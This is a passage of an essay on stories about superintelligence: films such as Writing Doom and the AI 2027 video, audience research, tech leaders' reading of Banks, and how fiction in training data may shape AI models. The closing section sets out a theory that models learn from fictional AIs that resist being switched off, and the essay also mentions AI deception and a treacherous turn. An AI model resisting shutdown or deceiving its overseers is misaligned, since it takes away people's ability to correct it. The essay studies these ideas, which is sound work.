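Shepherd explained her choices in a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Suzy Shepherd on Imagining Superintelligence and “Writing Doom”* (2024). She set the film in a single room because she had little time and money, and prepared by rewatching *12 Angry Men*. She also thought a spectacular film would remind people of *The Terminator* and make the danger seem crazier. Her own fear of AI had come from watching clever people follow an argument and fail to find a way out, rather than from spectacle.

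Suzy Shepherd used humour to keep *Writing Doom* from becoming a lecture. When Max says that chatbots now reason like undergraduates, someone replies, "Have you met an undergraduate?" Shepherd told the Future of Life Institute that her mother would never sit down and ask someone to tell her about AI, and that she wanted viewers to have a nice time even if they left no more interested in the subject than before.

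She chose the characters by generation and outlook so that most viewers would find someone like themselves at the table. Jerry and Max hold opposite positions, and she called the other three the battleground between them. Something each of the three already cares about helps them engage with the debate. The music lover, for example, realises that his own tastes are accidents of evolution.

Shepherd had read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2018 and thought she understood the subject. Then she wrote a line for a character who suggests turning the machine off, and thought, "maybe we can just turn it off". After that, whenever an argument didn't convince her, she had a character call it silly or contrived, and then she had to read until she could write the reply.

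An AI safety researcher approved the first draft of *Writing Doom*. About a week before the shoot, the film's writer showed it to a second reader, who found it interesting but not worrying because it left out the treacherous turn. In response, she added the part about the five-year-old's company, which she admits fits less neatly than the rest. The second reader also disliked a sentence she had copied from the website of the contest she was entering.

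She considered adding a second machine learning expert who disagrees with Max, but thought it might turn the scene into technobabble, and she didn't want to include weak counterarguments just for balance. Instead she had Max admit that the arguments are "really fuzzy" and that it may never happen. She also told the Future of Life Institute that faulty reasoning can produce just as good a film as sound reasoning, and that she could have made one about how AI risk doesn't matter. That seems right, especially for a film like hers, where viewers feel they have watched a fair debate.

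### A prize of $20,000

The contest was the Future of Life Institute's *Superintelligence Imagined* (2024), which asked for creative work explaining what superintelligence is and how it might threaten humanity. It drew more than 180 entries. The prizewinners included a graphic novel about a spaceship's AI, a set of magazine covers from the future and *The Great Plan*, a multimedia story by Karl von Wendt in which nobody is allowed to ask what the new data centres are for. The institute had planned to give $50,000 to five winners, but *Writing Doom* impressed it so much that it added a grand prize of $20,000. One of the nine judges praised Shepherd for turning the usual paperclip example into a chess game. The judges were specialists in the science and communication of AI risk, so their verdict is weak evidence of how a sceptic would react to the film.

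Shepherd needed the contest because short films usually play at a few festivals and then go largely unwatched on YouTube, where she had seen good ones get 12 views. A film of this length is too long for a phone feed and too short for an evening out. She would like to make a feature version.

*Writing Doom* escaped that fate. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum counted 507,000 views. If the average viewer watched a third of it, as the commenter assumed, people have spent about 76,000 hours watching it. One viewer wrote in *[Repost from Linkedin] Artificial Super Intelligence* (2025) that it was the best entertaining content on AI they had seen in a while, and recommended it to people of any background. They had found it by chance while scrolling through YouTube.

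### Ten minutes out of thirty-five

In *We're not ready for superintelligence*, Floyd (2025) goes through *AI 2027* in order, from clumsy AI agents to both endings, pausing for short "sidebars" on topics such as feedback loops and how misalignment happens. Viewers can follow his reactions, unlike those of the scenario's officials. He is a former actor with a gentle voice, and is so polished that some commenters guessed he was AI-generated.

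The video's makers had expected between 15,000 and 50,000 views. In a retrospective, 80,000 Hours (2025) reported the results for this video and the next one, about the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler".

| As of December 2025 | AI 2027 video | MechaHitler video |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Average share of the video seen | 29% | 35% |
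| New subscribers | About 197,000 | About 50,000 |
| Total cost, with staff time | About $160,000 | About $174,000 |

By March 2026, the first had passed 10 million views and the second 3 million. The first cost about 11 cents per hour watched.

The makers credit the video's success to its story, which makes people want to know what happens next. They also mention its cinematic look, which set it apart from the rest of YouTube, and the emotional weight of its ending. The look was partly luck, since they had been aiming for an ordinary explainer but the director, Phoebe Brooks, came from the film world. They also sent the video to a newsletter list of 500,000 people, and they consider it crucial that they kept testing new titles and thumbnails after the launch.

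The figures suggest that the subject of the *AI 2027* video contributed a good deal to its success. The MechaHitler video had the same presenter and house style and cost slightly more, but it drew less than a third as many views. It had been out for three months less, and a channel's second video is less of a novelty, but the gap is still large. Other people's videos about *AI 2027* also did well. One from the BBC World Service was an unusual success for the BBC, and one by the YouTuber Mithuna Yoganathan did about eight times as well as her average.

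The emotional ending is harder to credit, because most people can't have seen it. The video lasts about 35 minutes, so the average viewing of 29 per cent is about ten minutes. Video Highlight's *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence* reproduces the makers' list of chapters, and at ten minutes Floyd is just finishing the one on China. The AI's first deception comes two minutes later, the committee's choice at about 18 minutes and the ending in which everyone dies at about 20. Some people may have watched to the end while many others left early. But even if everyone else had left at once, the total hours watched would allow for only about two and a half million complete viewings, so the true number must be smaller. The ending may still have helped, because people who were moved by it could have sent the video to their friends, and 4 per cent of the video's traffic came from outside YouTube,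 against 1.1 per cent for the MechaHitler video.

A judge in Shepherd's contest had told the maker of Floyd's 34-minute film to cut it to between 10 and 15 minutes. Millions of people started watching the full-length version, but they watched for an average of ten minutes.

### The caveats come last

Of viewers' ratings of the AI 2027 video, 97.3 per cent were thumbs-up. According to 80,000 Hours, critical commenters found it too speculative or alarmist, disliked its framing of America against China, or thought that language models only predict text and could never become superintelligent. *Disbelieving AI 2027*, an episode of the podcast Increments, called it a "bleak portrayal" and promised to push back against the hype.

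Matt Reardon's main criticism of the AI 2027 video, which its makers report themselves, was that it doesn't make an argument. It narrates a series of events and explains why Agent-4 would turn against its makers only in a sidebar of under three minutes. *Writing Doom* has hardly any events but includes a reply to every objection. The AI 2027 video has about twenty times as many views, but it also had a famous scenario, a large mailing list and a professional launch, so the difference doesn't show that stories attract more viewers than arguments.

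A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that the video leaves out caveats that should be prominent. The scenario's dates depend heavily on its writers' personal guesses and on modelling choices that critics had already attacked. The commenter also thought the video implied more agreement among experts than exists, and cited a 2025 survey in which 76 per cent of AI experts thought existing approaches were unlikely to scale up to human-level AI. The question covered only existing approaches, so an expert could agree with the 76 per cent and still expect a new approach to produce human-level AI soon.

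The makers did include some opposing views. 80,000 Hours promised criticisms and counterarguments when it announced the video in *The AI 2027 scenario and what it means*, and the video's description links to the lead writer's later forecast. But the chapter in which Floyd steps back from the scenario starts 26 and a half minutes in. A viewer who leaves after ten minutes has heard a confident account of the next two years and none of that discussion. The commenter is right that the caveats belong near the beginning, even if a film that opened with them might lose viewers sooner.

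### What an hour of watching is worth

80,000 Hours says it has no good data on who watches the videos or whether watching changes what people do. It guesses that an hour of watching is worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading its website. At 11 cents per hour watched, the equivalent of one hour's reading therefore cost between 33 cents and $33, a range too wide to be very informative. 80,000 Hours considers even the higher price reasonable compared with its other programmes.

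Austin Chen and Marcus Abramovitch tried to compare AI safety videos by multiplying viewing time by the quality of the audience and the quality of the message. *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* argued in response that minutes are the wrong thing to count if the aim is to make people act. The objection seems sound, because someone who watches for ten minutes and then writes to a member of parliament adds no more to the total than someone who watches for ten minutes and does nothing.

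Two people in an online chat for AI safety workers named the AI 2027 video as the one thing they would recommend to a friend. But someone who showed it to friends reported that the friends dismissed the channel as more AI hype and doom.

### Liam 7 and a five-hour interview

Shepherd's next short film, *Seat at the Table*, is for people who know little about AI. Eva visits her father's company and meets its flagship AI, Liam, whom she imagines as a polite and very clever child. Her father's co-founder says that the newest version, Liam 7, is too dangerous to release, and Eva begins to wonder whether her father can control it.

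Early drafts of *Seat at the Table* dwelt more on the risks, and Shepherd got stuck. She recovered by remembering that AI had first drawn her in because it was interesting, and by giving the film a sense of wonder. Announcing the film, she wrote that AI stories, including her own, tend to be "doomy to the point of demotivating". The usual remedy, showing how good the future could be, does almost nothing to motivate her. In her next project she wants to try "making prevention sexy", which is roughly what Jerry's team started to plan for their season. She also asked people to show *Seat at the Table* to friends and report their reactions, because she finds it hard to judge a film's effect.

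The makers of the AI 2027 video moved towards argument instead. In March 2026 they released a film about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Messinger and Floyd explain that they felt their first two videos hadn't addressed their central message directly, and they wanted to go through at least one complete argument for why people might lose control of AI. Floyd interviewed Nate Soares for five hours, and the film also includes a sitting congressman and a former AI adviser to Donald Trump, who hold different views of the book. The makers also say where they disagree with it. They kept a story at the centre, this time Sable's, and built a web page to give viewers clearer next steps than before.

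Early comments were positive, but one viewer couldn't tell why Sable's virus stopped at 10 per cent or why the machine acted as it did at the end. Another thought the film might be too technical for a general audience and asked whether the makers had tested it on one.

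## What surveys and experiments show about audiences

Nobody seems to have published an experiment on whether a story about superintelligence changes what people believe. But researchers have asked the public about common stories of AI, tested the effect of articles and talks about AI risk, and studied the audiences of two famous disaster films. Their results suggest that a single story or article can make people more worried, at least for a while, but provide less evidence that it changes their opinions about policy.

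### Eight claims about AI

Cave, Coughlan and Dihal (2019), in *Scary Robots*, surveyed 1,078 people online in Britain and weighted the answers to match the population. They gave those who had heard of AI eight short claims about what it might do. These respondents said whether they had come across each claim in the media or in conversation, how they felt about it and how likely they thought it was.

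| What AI might do | Had heard this | Concerned | Excited | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the need for people in jobs and relationships | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% |
| Make daily life easier | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% |
| Enable computers to become more powerful than people | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% |
| Strengthen the military | 30% | 34% | 17% | 42% |
| Please people so well that they prefer it to human company | 20% | 51% | 8% | 18% |
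| Let people live forever | 19% | 21% | 25% | 19% |
| Become the perfect friend | 16% | 30% | 11% | 18% |
| Make people more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 8% | 12% |

The claim closest to superintelligence was that computers would become more powerful than people. Sixteen per cent of respondents thought this unlikely, and about twice as many thought it likely. Cave and colleagues labelled the claim "Uprising", but the wording people saw mentioned neither robots nor violence, so the answers don't show how many were picturing Skynet. The survey also doesn't show how many people had heard the claims in films, because the question about sources grouped films with newspapers and conversations.

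When 622 people described AI as they would to a friend, 156 mentioned robots, which Cave and colleagues attribute partly to the way films portray AI. Only 14 mentioned fiction, including six who named Steven Spielberg's *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* and two who named *The Terminator*. Fiction could still have a larger influence than these numbers suggest, since people can pick up an image from a film and forget where they saw it.

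When asked directly, many people name films as a source of information about AI. Kelley, Yang and colleagues surveyed 10,005 people in eight countries in July 2019 for *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2021). Forty per cent named films or TV shows, compared with 45 per cent for social media, 42 per cent for television reports and 13 per cent for using AI products. One American asked whether nobody watched films or read science fiction, because "It ALWAYS ends badly". The paper also cites a 2016 CBS poll in which only 19 per cent of respondents had seen none of several AI films, such as *The Terminator*. ChatGPT came out more than three years after the 2019 survey, so far more people must now know AI from using it.

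### Watching and worrying

Suppose a survey finds that people who watch a lot of science fiction worry more about AI. The films may have worried them, worried people may seek out such films, or something else may make people more likely both to watch and to worry. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) reviews a study in which people with more education and more interest in politics saw AI as riskier. If such people also watch more films about AI, viewing and worry will be linked even if the films have no effect.

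For example, suppose that half of a population follows politics, and that 60 per cent of this half worry about AI, compared with 30 per cent of everyone else. Suppose also that films have no effect on this worry. If 80 per cent of those who follow politics have seen a film, compared with 40 per cent of the others, then 50 per cent of people who have seen it are worried, compared with 37.5 per cent of those who haven't. A researcher who didn't know which people followed politics could easily attribute the whole gap to the film.

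*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), an earlier review, describes a Chinese study in which media use was instead associated with seeing the advantages of AI. The reviewers suggest that this may be because government-controlled media present AI favourably. To find out whether a story affects its audience, researchers have to choose at random who receives it.

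### Killer robots

In a 2018 paper, which they summarised for the website Good Authority, University of Massachusetts political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested whether thinking about science fiction made people more hostile to autonomous weapons. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which films and TV series they had seen from a list of hits, some of them about killer robots. Half the sample answered this before giving their opinions on autonomous weapons, and half afterwards. If thinking about science fiction had this effect, the first half should have been more opposed to the weapons.

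Young and Carpenter found that putting the list of films first made no significant difference overall, and neither did calling the weapons "killer robots". But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and their opposition was stronger if the list came first. The link between heavy viewing and opposition has the cause-and-effect problem just described. The effect of the order is better evidence because the order was assigned at random. However, the effect appeared only among the heaviest viewers, and researchers who look at enough subgroups will sometimes find one by chance.

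Campaigners for a ban on these weapons have been accused of frightening people with a phrase out of *The Terminator*. In a blog post for Duck of Minerva, Carpenter replies that they are "channeling popular concern about autonomous systems, not manufacturing it". The experiment supports her about the phrase, but it is weaker evidence about films because participants didn't watch any during it. Ticking titles on a list is very weak exposure to science fiction, and most participants had presumably been seeing killer robots on screen for decades.

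*It's the End of the World and They Know It* (Jones and Paris, 2018) tested the effects of dystopian stories such as *The Hunger Games*. According to PoliSciData's *Dystopian Fiction Fans Might Actually Welcome Violence*, its three experiments found that such stories increased support for radical and violent political action. The heroes of these stories are rebels, so audiences may have learned from the heroes' actions as well as from the dangers they face. If so, Tegmark's story of the Omega Team might make some readers more tolerant of a well-meant coup without making them more worried about AI.

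### A scenario against an argument

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) makes the most direct comparison of a scenario with an argument about AI risk. Field surveyed 111 AI experts and randomly assigned each expert one of four readings. The first was Stuart Russell's summary of the worry about misaligned AI, and the second was Bill Joy's essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", which is mostly about other technologies. The third came from former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which Field chose as a vivid and emotional scenario. The fourth was a *WIRED* article that mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction.

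The experts rated nine statements before and after reading, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Their concern rose slightly, but Field found no statistically significant differences between the readings. Russell's passage was the most popular. When asked what was implausible about their reading, one expert complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

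This doesn't show that scenarios and arguments work equally well. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 for each reading. With groups that small, the survey would usually miss any difference below about 0.6 standard deviations, which would already be a large effect for a few minutes' reading. The participants were also experts, many with firm views already. *Situational Awareness*, moreover, is largely an argument from trends and has no characters.

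Arguments about AI risk can even make people less worried. In *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, the think tank AI Impacts describes polls of about 570 people, 500 of them in the main poll. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would wipe out or disempower humanity, read one of eleven short texts, and estimated it again. In the first poll, far more people lowered their estimate than raised it.

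AI Impacts found that every text, including a control, scored between 2 and 3 out of 5 for how compelling it was. Texts about ordinary human processes getting out of control raised people's estimates the most, followed by texts about dangerous new agents, the subject of most fiction about superintelligence. An appeal to expert opinion, which campaigners often use, did worst.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, found a clearer effect with longer texts. After reading excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks from AI, 97 Americans viewed AI's effect on society less positively and had less confidence in safety testing. But the results were inconclusive on whether the excerpts changed their views on whether people might lose control of AI, the belief closest to the subject of a takeoff story.

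The main part of the experiment tested the effect of wording. Another 718 people read neutral articles about language models or recommendation systems, in versions that either described the software in human terms or avoided doing so. The first version said nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". The wording made little or no difference to readers' opinions. That is mildly reassuring about Urban calling Turry "she", though Hou and colleagues tested only one reading, and none of their articles described a machine with a secret plan.

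### An evening at Harvard

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on 11 March 2026. Attendees didn't have to read the book. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, Kestin questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35, and the audience asked questions. Of about 180 attendees, 89 completed the survey both before and after the event.

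The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 per cent. This overstates the change, because people chose among seven ranges and the median moved up only one. The average rose less, from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 didn't change it. They were also asked to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded".

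The largest effect was on newcomers. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, 9 raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. None of the 10 self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it. This fits the common-sense idea that an argument most affects people who haven't heard it. But most of the audience was concerned about AI before Soares spoke. Beforehand, 93 per cent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 per cent of American voters in a 2023 poll. Soares also co-wrote the book, gave the talk and helped write up the results. The survey was anonymous, but some people may still have given the answer they thought was expected.

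People who have just read a warning can easily tell what the researcher hopes to hear, which is a bigger problem when the researcher simply asks whether they have changed their minds. In a pilot study described on the Effective Altruism Forum, Wilson gave people educational material about catastrophic risks from AI. They spent an average of three minutes on it, and 79 per cent then said they were more concerned. At Harvard, Kestin and Soares compared answers from before and after an hour-long event, and 33 per cent of people had raised their estimates. These figures aren't directly comparable because the audiences and questions were different.

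### Dates, jobs and a story about yourself

A forecast alone seems to have little effect on people's views. Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave people different dates, between 2026 and 2060, for the arrival of AI able to transform the economy. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), an earlier date made people slightly more worried about their jobs but didn't significantly change their views on government safety nets. The year in the title of *AI 2027* may therefore matter less to readers than its authors and critics assume, although nobody has tested the scenario with a different date.

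*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) describes message tests with 1,063 people. Messages about risks to jobs and children had the most potential to get people to act, while messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. A writer who wants readers to act might therefore do better with a family arguing about children, like Stross's, than with nanobots. But a message that gets people to act on jobs won't necessarily make them think about superintelligence.

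Stories can make a distant risk feel closer. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that helps people write a story about their own life in a possible future. They compared this with reading a short expert account in two experiments, one with 1,007 people on cuts to science funding and one with 894 on attacks on satellites. Writing the story made the risk feel closer than reading the expert account did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. This means that if one person were picked at random from each group, the story writer would feel closer to the risk about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect.

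In the experiments by Ashkinaze and colleagues, the AI supplied most of the concrete detail, and the participants supplied the emotion and the first-person view. Both are scarce in *AI 2027*, which names no ordinary people. But people can feel close to a risk without thinking it likely, and writing a story takes more work than reading one. *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (2025) describes an experiment on local political questions that had a similarly limited result. Stories based on personal experience earned more respect and trust than stories based mainly on opinions, but they did not change people's positions.

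### How fiction persuades

AI Impacts' participants often became less worried in response to an argument. Psychologists have long suspected that readers resist stories less than arguments, because a reader who wants to know what happens next is not looking for mistakes. Melanie Green and Timothy Brock named this absorption "transportation" in 2000 and wrote a questionnaire to measure it. They asked readers, for instance, whether they could picture the events and whether their minds wandered. In one of their stories, a psychiatric patient kills a little girl in a shopping mall. The more absorbed readers were, the more their beliefs afterwards agreed with the story and the fewer passages they marked as seeming false.

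Green and Brock found that presenting a story as fact or fiction generally made no difference to readers' beliefs. Kokotajlo's distinction between a forecast and a novel may therefore have very little effect on what readers absorb, even if it matters a great deal to the writer. J. Furman Daniel III and Paul Musgrave make a similar argument about politics in an article quoted by the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money (2018). They argue that people build "synthetic experiences" from both the facts and the fiction in a story, rather than keeping only the facts, and then use those experiences to understand the world.

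On average, stories have a modest effect on beliefs. In 2016, Kurt Braddock and James Dillard combined 37 comparisons, with more than 7,000 participants, and found a correlation of 0.17 between being given a story and holding the beliefs it supports. In a population split evenly on a question, that is like 58 per cent of people given the story agreeing with it, compared with 42 per cent of those not given it. The correlation with attitudes was about the same.

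A story's effect can also grow after people finish it. In 2007, Markus Appel and Tobias Richter gave 81 people either a story that included false claims about the real world or a control story. Those who read the false claims believed them more, and the effect was larger in a group tested two weeks later. One explanation is that people remember a claim longer than they remember that it came from a story. If the same applies to films about AI, a survey taken right after a screening could underestimate their effect. But people form opinions about a technology over years, and this study covered only two weeks.

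None of this shows that absorption itself causes belief. Researchers can randomly assign people to read a story but not to become absorbed in it, and people who already agree with a story may find it easier to enjoy. The claims in Appel and Richter's study were also small factual ones. Accepting a wrong fact about health from a novel changes little else that a person believes, whereas coming to expect a superintelligence means revising much of their picture of the future.

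### *The Day After* and *The Day After Tomorrow*

About 100 million Americans watched *The Day After* when ABC broadcast it on 20 November 1983. The film shows a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri and survivors slowly dying of radiation sickness. William Adams and colleagues at George Washington University polled Americans shortly before and after the broadcast and found almost no change in their views on nuclear policy, although many people had expected the film to turn the public against nuclear weapons.

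Weeks of publicity preceded the film, so some opinions may have changed before the first poll. ABC followed the film with a debate that included Henry Kissinger and Carl Sagan, so the second poll measured the effect of the whole evening. Most viewers also knew already that a nuclear war would be terrible. They disagreed about how to prevent one, which the film doesn't answer.

Ronald Reagan saw the film in advance and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed" and that the country had to do all it could to have a deterrent and to see that a nuclear war never happened. A supporter of disarmament could have felt just as depressed and drawn the opposite conclusion about deterrence. Similarly, JD Vance took the danger in *AI 2027* seriously but still worried about what would happen if America paused and China didn't.

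Researchers found stronger effects for *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), in which global warming brings on a new ice age within days. Anthony Leiserowitz surveyed Americans after its release and found that viewers were more concerned about global warming than non-viewers, even after he allowed for differences such as their politics. About half the viewers said the film had made them more worried. But only about one adult in ten had seen it, so it made at most about 5 per cent of the public more worried, and Leiserowitz found no shift in national opinion.

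In Britain, Thomas Lowe and colleagues questioned cinema audiences before and after the film. Viewers came out more concerned about climate change and more motivated to act, but they thought the resulting extreme events were less likely than they had before. Many had trouble telling the science from the fiction. They may have assumed that a climate disaster would look like the one in the film, and decided that it wouldn't happen.

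That result is the most useful warning for people who write about takeoff, because their stories also compress huge changes into a short time. Turry's mile-high stacks of paper may frighten readers while making the whole idea seem less likely. If a survey measured only worry, the story would look successful even if it had made readers more doubtful.

Neither film closely matches a story about superintelligence. In 1983 people knew that nuclear weapons existed and what two of them had done to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and in 2004 climate scientists had long records of rising temperatures. People have to accept that a superintelligence could exist before they worry about what it would do. A story can therefore change their beliefs more, as the newcomers at Harvard suggest, but they can also dismiss it more easily as science fiction.

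### Volunteers, delays and the news

People who picked up *A Fire Upon the Deep* or clicked on the *AI 2027* video were probably already more interested in AI than average, so a survey of them can't show what effect the work had. A randomized experiment avoids this problem but creates another, because participants are paid to read to the end, whereas the average viewing of the *AI 2027* video lasted ten minutes.

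Most researchers also measure opinions within the hour. Kestin and Soares measured them the same evening, and Hou and colleagues did so in a single session. Nobody knows how many of the 29 people who raised their estimates at Harvard still held their new estimates a month later.

Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025), in *The Science Fiction Science Method*, suggest that experimental scientists avoid studying future technologies because they doubt that reactions to an imagined technology reveal much about reactions to the real thing. That doubt is a good reason for caution about predicting behaviour, but it matters less here because a study of these stories would measure reactions to the imagined technology itself. Cost is not much of an obstacle either. To detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations reliably, a researcher needs about 400 people in each of two groups, which would cost about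 $13,000 at the $16.50 that Hou and colleagues paid each participant. That is less than a tenth of the cost of making the *AI 2027* video. Testing people again after a month would cost more, since some would drop out.

Some experiments with films have begun. The registration for *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* describes a trial, planned for 16 to 27 June 2026, that randomly assigns people to one of three video conditions, but its questions are mainly about jobs, income, taxes and regulation.

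News about AI also makes the effect of stories harder to measure now. ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI*, published in May 2026, reports a King's College London survey in which two-thirds of the public wanted AI companies closely regulated even if that slowed development. Since then, people have heard about real incidents involving AI systems, some of which resemble plots in this genre. If a new survey finds more fear, researchers won't be able to tell how much came from stories and how much from the news, which may also have made the stories easier to believe. A randomized experiment can still compare two groups who have heard the same news, but both may now be so worried that a story has little further effect.

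## AI developers who read the stories and AI models trained on them

Unlike most people who read *A Fire Upon the Deep* or watch *Her*, the people who run AI companies make decisions that affect how AI turns out. Some of them recommend science fiction as a guide to the future. Developers also train AI models on enormous collections of text that include fiction about AI. A story might help to bring about what it describes by influencing either the developers or the models.

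### Elon Musk and the Culture

In July 2026 Elon Musk, whose companies make chatbots, humanoid robots and rockets, told Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist that AI might exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years. He expected robots and AI to produce so much by 2036 that money would no longer matter. For a sense of this future, he suggested reading Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, which he called the best vision of an AI future he had read (*The full-length interview with Elon Musk*, 2026).

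Banks, a Scottish novelist who died in 2013, published the ten volumes between 1987 and 2012. The Culture is a civilisation spread across the galaxy and governed by superintelligent AIs called Minds. Its people have engineered, near-perfect bodies and don't have to work. *Elon's Favorite Sci-Fi Prophet Was Wrong* (Ferguson, 2026) describes them as playing their way through life and consulting AI whenever they like. They have no money, private property or coercive laws.

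People building AI have obvious reasons to like the Minds, which are far more capable than humans but look after them anyway. Nobody has to keep them locked up or win a war against them. They are also likeable and funny. Minds run the Culture's starships, which have joking names such as *Just Read the Instructions*, and lesser machines talk in a similar style. Ferguson, a historian who finds the books unsatisfying, compares one drone to "a rather insufferable Glaswegian undergraduate". Even a clever author can't write superhuman thought, so Banks got round Campbell's objection by writing wit instead.

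Banks also avoided the takeoff. The novels take place long after the Culture built its first Minds, so he never had to show how anyone made them kind. The novels therefore don't help developers with this, the hardest part of building a Mind. Ferguson lists the AI's friendliness among four assumptions the series depends on, and considers it very unlikely.

Minton Beddoes reminded Musk that about ten years earlier he had feared people would at best become the machines' pet Labradors. He replied that Labradors are pretty happy. She had started reading *Excession*, one of the Culture novels, because of him, and she later told him she didn't find its future very appealing because people have no agency in it. "They have agency," he said. When she replied that it was minimal compared with the Minds', he answered, "In their small way."

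Musk had once used Banks to support the opposite view. According to Diário de Notícias' *A “Cultura” de amanhãs pós-escassez vendida por Musk e outros 'technolords'*, a Portuguese opinion column, he argued that people would need something like the "neural lace", a brain implant in the novels, so that AI wouldn't treat them as pets. He also named SpaceX's floating landing platforms after Culture ships. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, has said that Banks's giant space habitats influenced his plans for his rocket company. The column also counts Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI as admirers, but mostly because they talk about abundance, an idea they could have got from many other places.

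### Seven novels for Altman's singularity

Altman went further the same month, saying on the podcast Relentless, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Mental Floss reported that experts disagreed, because AI still relies on human input and control. In Vinge's sense of the word, Altman's claim would mean that minds smarter than ours are already driving events.

To show readers what a singularity might be like, Mental Floss summarised seven novels. Three of them were *Accelerando*, *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* and *A Fire Upon the Deep*. The other four were these:

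- *Dune: The Butlerian Jihad* (2002), by Brian Herbert and Kevin J. Anderson, in which a computer that exists on many worlds tries to enslave humanity and loses a brutal war.
- *Daemon* (2006), by Daniel Suarez, in which a dead programmer's software takes over companies and sets off a civil war.
- *The Golden Age*, by John C. Wright, in which everyone is rich and the hero discovers that he has erased centuries of his own memories.
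- *Permutation City*, by Greg Egan, in which wealthy people keep running copies of themselves and buy them a supposedly safe digital world.

Nothing on this list would reassure a reader that Altman's news was good. Wright's peaceful society comes closest, but Mental Floss thought people had given up their rebelliousness and individuality to get it.

### The Torment Nexus

Stross complained in 2023 that rich technologists had mistaken dystopias for road maps. The best-known version of this complaint is a joke the comedy writer Alex Blechman posted on Twitter in 2021. In it, a novelist invents the Torment Nexus as a warning, and a technology company then proudly announces that it has built the Torment Nexus, from the classic novel *Don't Create the Torment Nexus*.

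The joke describes Altman's use of *Her* to promote a talking assistant fairly well, but it fits Musk and Banks poorly because the Culture is a utopia. Critics instead accuse Musk of misunderstanding it. Literary Hub's *Elon Musk Just Doesn’t Understand the Sci-Fi Visions of Iain M. Banks* (2025) makes the charge in its title, and Melender's Finnish essay *Luku 42 muutti Elon Muskin elämän* (2026) extends it to many technology billionaires. The obvious mismatch is political. Banks supported the Scottish Socialist Party, and nobody in the Culture could own a company, while Musk holds more than 80 per cent of the votes in SpaceX. When Minton Beddoes said that Banks had a very different political philosophy, Musk replied that he wasn't sure he entirely agreed.

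It is hard to show that Musk did anything because of Banks's novels, whether or not he understands them. Ferguson writes that Musk explicitly acknowledged getting his ideas about AI straight from Banks. But in the exchange about the novels, Musk only recommended them, and he may have done so because they matched what he already thought.

Musk's record is a rough test of whether the novels shaped his attitude to AI. In June 2018 he called himself a utopian anarchist of the kind Banks described. In 2023 he signed a letter asking for a slowdown in AI, and in 2025 he put the chance of killer robots wiping out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent. By July 2026 he had decided to "look on the bright side" and doubted that people should press a stop button even if they had one. He admired the same novels before and after this change, so they can't explain it.

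Musk explained that he had founded OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, that Anthropic had then split off from OpenAI, and that everything he did seemed to speed AI up. Since he couldn't stop it, he said, he might as well join in. *Elon Musk's vision of the future*, The Economist's write-up of the interview, remarks that his optimism "conveniently serves his own interests". Banks may have given Musk a pleasant picture of a future he had decided to pursue for other reasons.

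Fiction may still have influenced him earlier and in a more general way. *Star Wars* was the first film he saw in a cinema, at about six, and he said it blew his mind. Asked whether his life had been about making that kind of future happen, he said yes. But he was talking about spaceships, and millions of other children saw the film at that age and did not go on to found rocket companies.

People who like computers often like science fiction, so many AI developers, and many of the people trying to stop them, would have favourite novels even if the novels had no effect on their work. Yudkowsky has written that he found his life's work as a teenager, when he read Vinge's remark about being "precipitated over an abyss". He first set out to build a superintelligence and now wants governments to ban it. The passage seems to have convinced him that the subject mattered more than anything else,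 but not to have settled what he should do about it.

### How a story about AI reaches an AI

Stories might influence AI models more directly. In Gwern's Clippy story, a model reads about an evil AI and decides that it may be that AI. The theory behind recent experiments has four steps, none of which requires a model to reach any conclusion about itself.

1. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, a stage called pretraining. The text includes novels and film summaries in which AI turns on people, and also news articles and safety research about how it might.
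2. To predict such text well, the model has to learn how AI characters usually behave. If most of them resist being switched off, it learns to expect that.
3. Developers then tell the model that it is an AI assistant. It has to predict what an AI assistant would do, and one source for this is what it learned about AI characters.
4. In a second stage, post-training, developers reward the behaviour they want. If they leave out some kind of situation, the model may fall back on the earlier pattern when it meets one.

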